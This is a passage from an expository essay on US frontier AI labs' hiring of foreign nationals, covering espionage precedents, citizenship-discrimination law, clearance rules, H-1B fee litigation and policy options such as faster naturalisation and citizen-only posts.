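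There is some evidence of harm as well. Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence about economic espionage, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research, some of it military. Most seem to have broken no law. They took what they had learned with them, and a search for stolen files would not have detected that.

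But the senators went well beyond this when they described Chinese nationals as people "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". The 3,200 figure counts approvals, and the letter as reported includes no figure for how many of those people stole anything. Party membership is also weak evidence of spying, since about one in fourteen Chinese people is a member and many join to help their careers. Much of the work at the non-weapons laboratories is published in journals that anyone in Beijing can read.

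In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress had already restricted Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens' access to the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, while allowing waivers. Cotton would extend the exclusion of Chinese nationals to laboratories where most of the research is open. If Genesis brings sensitive AI work into those laboratories, the department could instead restrict access to that work and leave access to the particle accelerators unchanged.

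The senators' historical example does little to support a ban on foreign nationals. The newspaper reports that, according to the CIA, Chinese espionage in the 1990s gave China secrets about all of the United States' deployed nuclear warheads. The best-known suspects from that period were American citizens. Peter Lee, a Chinese-born physicist and naturalised citizen who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing secrets about laser research to Chinese scientists.

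Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist from Taiwan who had also become a US citizen, spent nine months in solitary confinement on suspicion of giving weapons secrets to China. The government charged him with 59 counts and eventually dropped all but one, for mishandling restricted data. The judge apologised to him in court. Both men had held clearances, and a ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to them because they were US citizens.

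## Open hiring, discrimination law and immigration policy

If a lab employed only US citizens, the citizenship rule would no longer exclude any of its staff, though the lab would still have to wait for clearances. Federal law forbids most forms of citizens-only hiring, and the labs are moving in the opposite direction.

### Whom discrimination law protects

In 1986 Congress required employers to check that new hires could legally work in the United States. Some members worried that employers would respond by avoiding anyone who seemed foreign, so Congress also banned discrimination based on citizenship status. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), an employer may not fire or refuse to hire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals are US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents.

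Visa holders are not on the list, so section 1324b would not stop a lab from turning away the engineer from Bangalore today because she is on an H-1B. The section will protect her once she has her green card, but a permanent resident who doesn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses that protection. For her, that would happen some time in 2032.

The ban on citizenship-status discrimination covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee, but does not mention promotions or assignments. A lab can therefore hire without regard to citizenship and then choose citizens from its existing staff for a cleared team.

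Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 separately bars employers as large as a frontier lab from discriminating by national origin in hiring, pay, promotion and assignments. It protects everyone, including visa holders, but national origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from, not their citizenship. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Espinoza v. Farah* in 1973. A clothing manufacturer in Texas had refused to hire a Mexican citizen as a seamstress because it employed only US citizens. She lost, partly because nearly all the workers at the factory were Mexican Americans. The court added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if its purpose or effect was to discriminate by national origin.

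A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would be much harder to defend than a rule against hiring foreigners, because it singles out one country. A lab that rejected a naturalised American because he was born in Shanghai would clearly break the law. A lab that rejected everyone with parents in China would mostly turn away people of Chinese origin, so it would have to show that the rule was necessary for the job. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to stop pursuing most cases that rest on a rule's unequal effects, but applicants can still sue.

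Visa holders may also be able to sue under section 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law that many courts read as forbidding private employers to discriminate against non-citizens in making contracts, including employment contracts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided that the law also protects US citizens, in a case brought by a man who alleged that Meta preferred to hire visa holders. A San Francisco lab that refused to hire anyone on a visa might therefore comply with section 1324b but still be liable under section 1981.

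### When a lab may require citizenship

Section 1324b allows employers to require citizenship when they must do so to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. The attorney general can also allow the requirement where it is essential for doing business with a government agency. Clinton's order limits clearances to citizens, and ClearanceJobs explains that employers may therefore lawfully reserve jobs that need access to classified information for citizens. Title VII has its own exception for people who do not meet a national security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on a job.

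The exception applies to one job at a time. The Justice Department (2012) wrote in a guidance letter that an employer must show that it has to discriminate for the "specific position at issue", and must examine the relevant rule or contract to determine this. A lab whose contract calls for five cleared analysts can't use the exception to reserve fifty security jobs for citizens.

An employer may also prefer a citizen over a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified. This exception is of limited use to a lab because finalists for a specialised job are rarely equal. The lab would also have to compare actual candidates, so it could not reject a green card holder before reading her application.

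Export controls do not exempt citizens-only hiring from discrimination law, though many employers have assumed they do. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the rules on arms and commercial exports contain no hiring requirements. An employer may need a licence for staff who are not US persons, but the licence governs only what they can see after they join.

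Three companies got this wrong in different ways:

- **Honda Aircraft** published at least 25 job postings in 2015 and 2016 that were open only to citizens, or only to citizens and green card holders. The Justice Department found that the company had misunderstood the export rules, and Honda Aircraft paid a penalty of $44,626.
- **General Motors** did hire permanent residents, but required them to show an unexpired foreign passport for its export checks. It also combined those checks with the form that proves permission to work. It paid $365,000 in a settlement with the Justice Department.
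- **SpaceX** claimed for years that it could hire only citizens and green card holders, according to a lawsuit that the Justice Department filed in 2023. The suit alleged that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum for jobs that ranged from rocket engineer to dishwasher.

The charge against SpaceX never reached a full hearing. A federal court in Texas paused the case because of doubts about whether the administrative judges who hear such cases are constitutional. In February 2025, the Justice Department moved to dismiss the case permanently (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025).

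The Justice Department has changed its priorities without any change to section 1324b. In 2025 it relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which pursues companies that favour visa holders over Americans. The department says its settlement with the recruiter Compunnel, which included a $255,420 penalty, was the ninth since the relaunch. The Justice Department (2026) has also announced a settlement with OpenAI over discrimination against American workers. Settlements under the initiative require employers to train their recruiters and to stop restricting jobs by citizenship without a lawful reason.

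OpenAI has had to answer for the way it treated American applicants in the same year that administration officials floated barring foreign staff from frontier models. A lab can find it hard to address both complaints, particularly when it sponsors employees for green cards. In 2023, Apple agreed to $18.25 million in back pay and $6.75 million in penalties after the Justice Department found that its recruitment practices had deterred American applicants. Apple had to advertise many of the jobs involved before it could sponsor a foreign employee for permanent residence. A lab that wants its foreign engineers to become citizens, and so eligible for clearances, usually has to start with the same kind of advertisement.

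### Three job advertisements

Suppose a lab drafts three advertisements and puts "US citizens only" at the top of each.

| Job | May the lab say "US citizens only"? | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst on a Pentagon contract that requires a Top Secret clearance | Yes | "The contract requires a clearance, which is open only to US citizens" |
| Security engineer, no government contract | No | "Some members of this team may later be invited to apply for a clearance" |
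| Research scientist who will use controlled technology | No | "We may need an export licence for some staff who are not US persons" |

The first advertisement is lawful because the contract requires the clearance and Clinton's executive order requires citizenship. It would become unlawful if the lab wrote "US-born citizens" or rejected all dual nationals, since neither the order nor the contract requires that. Its legality is a little less certain if an agency has sponsored the lab through a memorandum of understanding instead of a contract. The lab could still rely on the order, but it would have to show that the analyst needs classified access to do the job.

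A security chief is most likely to want the second advertisement, because she can reasonably expect an agency to offer briefings one day and doesn't want a team that can't attend. But that expectation doesn't make the restriction a legal requirement. A permanent resident with the right experience who saw the advertisement and didn't apply could file a charge within 180 days. A judge could order the lab to pay a penalty for each person it discriminated against and to hire the people it turned away, with back pay going back up to two years before the charge.

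The lab can lawfully get much of what the security chief wants by asking for experience tracking foreign intelligence services, as long as the job uses that experience. Many applicants who have it will be citizens, but a Canadian with a green card who learned the work in Ottawa could also apply. Once the team is in place, the lab can choose which citizens on it to put forward for clearances.

Even the June 2026 Commerce letter would not have justified the third advertisement, because the letter didn't restrict permanent residents. The lab might hesitate to hire a researcher on a visa who couldn't access its newest model for months. Section 1324b allows the lab to reject the researcher for that reason, though section 1981 may not, and refusing all visa holders would exclude a large share of its applicants.

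### Visa filings and the $100,000 fee

Labs have responded to tighter immigration rules by filing for more foreign workers. Business Today, citing Business Insider's analysis of federal labour data, reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 in the same quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in March, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. Over the same period, Microsoft's fell by 20 percent, Amazon's by 30 percent and Google's by 64 percent amid layoffs.

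These are small numbers for companies that were growing very fast, and certification by the Labor Department is only an early step towards a visa. Employers use the same form to extend a worker's visa or hire a visa holder from another employer. The figures therefore don't show that the foreign share of either lab's staff rose, though they do show that neither lab was trying to become a citizens-only company.

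The rise came despite a new fee. Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B visa. In September 2025 Trump raised the cost to $100,000 for many new workers by proclamation. He argued that companies were using the programme to replace Americans with cheaper labour. The government could make exceptions in the national interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025).

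On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He held that it was a tax Congress had never authorised, and barred the government from collecting it. The appeals court in Boston refused in July to suspend his ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump extended the fee in September for another year, to 21 September 2027, although the government still could not collect it. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported at the time that the government's appeal was pending, as was a separate appeal by the US Chamber of Commerce, which had lost its own challenge.

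Even if Trump wins, the fee may not change much at frontier labs. It doesn't apply to renewals or to people already in the United States on student visas, and Raymond notes that few employers have paid it. A lab would owe nothing extra to hire a new Stanford graduate from Seoul, but it would owe $100,000 to hire a star researcher in London. One recruiter told Business Insider that this was "a rounding error" compared with the cost of losing the right person. The fee would burden start-ups and universities more.

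Other changes may matter more in the long run. The government now gives higher-paid applicants better odds in the H-1B lottery, which favours labs over most other employers. But the day Trump extended the H-1B fee, he also ordered closer scrutiny of companies that hire foreign workers, particularly those accused of laying off Americans while using the visas (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

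### Where excluded researchers would go

Samuel Hammond, who made the estimate of 50 to 65 percent, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI have both argued that shutting out foreign researchers would weaken American labs and send expertise to their rivals. The first claim is easier to support than the second.

One lab could probably replace its foreign researchers if it paid enough. Suppose 1,000 people, 400 of them citizens, apply for 10 jobs, and ability is spread the same way among citizens and foreigners. A lab that considers everyone hires the top 1 percent. A lab that considers only citizens hires the top 2.5 percent of them, who are still very good. But if every lab hired only citizens, the industry would, on Hammond's figures, need two to three times as many citizen researchers as it now employs. Training one takes years, so labs would mostly be hiring them from each other.

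Most of the Chinese researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment traced were still at American institutions six years later, a fairly encouraging sign for the United States that foreign researchers stay. That doesn't show what they would do if the labs dismissed them. The inflow may be weakening if The Economist's sample of conference authors is representative, since most of the Chinese-trained researchers in it had stayed in China.

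Hostility alone can push people out, though not necessarily to a rival country. In 2025 a researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40 percent of his reasons for leaving. Another researcher with the same name left OpenAI that year and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. In 2023 Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the United States. Many of them may never leave, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond.

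The most famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War the US government let him work on secret projects although he was a Chinese citizen. In 1950 it withdrew his clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. After five years under restrictions he went to China and led its missile programme.

Qian's story is a better argument against driving out people who already know a lab's secrets than against a stricter policy for new hires. A Chinese graduate who never works at an American lab may still join a Chinese company, but she won't bring an American lab's training methods with her. If a lab hires her and dismisses her after four years, the Chinese company may get both her and the methods. A government that wanted fewer foreign researchers at frontier labs would do much less damage by slowing recruitment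 than by ordering labs to remove current staff.

Some jobs would also move abroad without the researchers changing employer. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals couldn't get enough H-1B visas, they hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Google's parent company is expanding in India, according to Geo News. For threat briefings, this is worse than hiring the same people in California, because the lab has to secure access to its systems from more places and an American agency can't easily send someone to talk to an engineer in Bangalore.

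### Security costs that fall on other people

The labs' enthusiasm for foreign talent is weak evidence that open hiring is safe. A lab gets nearly all the benefit of hiring a brilliant engineer. If she steals the model's weights, the lab loses some revenue and reputation, but a hostile state might use the model to attack hospitals or power grids. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

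The invented figures used earlier for insider risk, in which each foreign employee added $4 million in expected theft damage without controls, illustrate how large the gap could be. If the lab itself would suffer only a tenth of the damage, its share is $400,000. Suppose a foreign engineer is worth $1 million more to the lab than the best available citizen. The lab will hire her because it expects to gain, even though the hire costs the country more than it brings the lab.

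Competition makes this worse. A lab that turned her down for the public's sake would probably see a rival hire her the next week.

This is the best argument for letting the government, rather than the labs, decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the government should decide by nationality. If the lab adds controls that stop nine thefts in ten, the expected cost of hiring her falls to $400,000, well below the $1 million she is worth, and both the lab and the country gain. But labs will tend to spend too little on controls for the same reason that they hire too freely, so the government might have to require the controls or make labs pay for more of the damage. Unlike a hiring ban, either measure would also reduce thefts by citizens.

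### Faster permanent residence and citizenship

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. In its final report in 2021, the commission proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving green cards to everyone who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an accredited American university. Jim Langevin, then a congressman from Rhode Island, introduced a narrower bill in 2020 covering scientists whose work was essential to national security, starting at 10 people a year and rising to 100.

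Getting a green card earlier would start the five-year wait for citizenship sooner, but it would not give a researcher access to classified briefings. For an Indian-born researcher in the second employment-based category, removing the green card queue could cut the time to a Top Secret clearance from around nineteen years to perhaps seven. That would be a large improvement for a lab's workforce in the 2030s, but it would not help the lab stop a theft planned for this month.

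Congress could also shorten the five-year residence requirement for citizenship. The law already lets the government naturalise people after one year of residence if they have made an "extraordinary contribution" to national security or American intelligence. But it allows only five such cases a year, and maintaining a company's password software probably wouldn't qualify. If Congress raised the limit to several hundred and made vetted lab staff eligible, the engineer from Bangalore might attend a classified briefing in about two years. She would have to give up her Indian citizenship, because India doesn't allow its citizens to hold another.

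The army tried something similar with a programme called MAVNI, which began taking recruits in 2009. More than 10,000 foreigners with needed languages or medical skills enlisted and could become citizens within months. The Pentagon closed it to new recruits in 2016 because of security concerns. One of the last recruits was Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who had been working for China's Ministry of State Security. He told the army he had had no contact with a foreign government, and a court later sentenced him to eight years in prison.

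Ji was one of 10,000, and most of the others served without trouble. But a fast route to citizenship for foreign nationals at frontier labs would attract the same intelligence services that the briefings are about, so thorough vetting would have to come first, and that would take investigators away from other cases.

Faster naturalisation would also help Chinese researchers, the largest foreign group, the least. An engineer from China could become a citizen in a year and still be denied a clearance because his parents live in Chengdu, much like the mechanical engineer who lost his case in July. The policy would work best for people from countries such as Britain, Canada and India.

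### Wider use of limited authorizations

Issuing limited access authorizations to more foreign nationals would change almost nothing for threat briefings under the present rules, because an authorization can't cover intelligence information. This remedy also appears to have no prominent supporter in the debate about AI labs.

Letting named foreign engineers see specified warnings about their own company would require the Pentagon to amend its regulation and the Director of National Intelligence to agree. This change could take months less than any immigration reform and would not have to involve Congress. An agency might approve 10 people at a lab in advance, each for warnings about the systems they run.

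Foreign employees' access would still depend on their nationality if the information had to be releasable to their home countries. A British engineer might see a good deal, and an Indian engineer might see some. No Chinese citizen would see anything, since the United States will not clear a report on Chinese spying for release to China. Dropping the requirement would give the Indian engineer more access, but officials would then be relying only on their trust in the individual, and a mistake would harm the agency whose source was at risk.

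Britain relies less on citizenship. Its vetting system does not require it of every applicant, but normally expects five years' residence in the country for the middle level of clearance and ten for the highest. Departments can reserve particular posts for British citizens. A similar residence rule would address the difficulty of checking an applicant's past abroad, and the engineer from Bangalore might well meet it. It would not reduce the risk of pressure on relatives, which officials would still have to judge case by case.

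### Citizen-only rules for a few posts

The opposite approach is to accept the citizenship rule and have citizens hold the posts where a classified warning is most likely to matter. Just Security comes closest to proposing this when it suggests keeping Chinese citizens out of certain weapons-related tests and leaving the rest of a lab's work open to them. A broader version would reserve the 20 or so jobs that give direct control over model weights for citizens.

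A lab couldn't lawfully do this on its own when it hires, because section 1324b protects permanent residents in those jobs as in any other. Congress, a regulation or a government contract would have to require it. The change would affect about 20 people on a research staff of 1,000, and the lab would probably lose less talent than under any wider ban.

Reserving jobs for citizens helps with briefings only if the government guesses correctly which jobs will matter. If it reserves the jobs protecting the model weights and the next warning concerns a flaw in the cooling system, the only person who understands that system may still be a foreign national who can't attend the briefing. Removing foreign nationals from the reserved jobs they now hold would also be a mistake. A citizen who replaced a foreign engineer could attend the briefing but wouldn't know her software as well. The lab could avoid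 most of that loss by applying the rule only to future vacancies and paying her to train her successor before she moved to another team.
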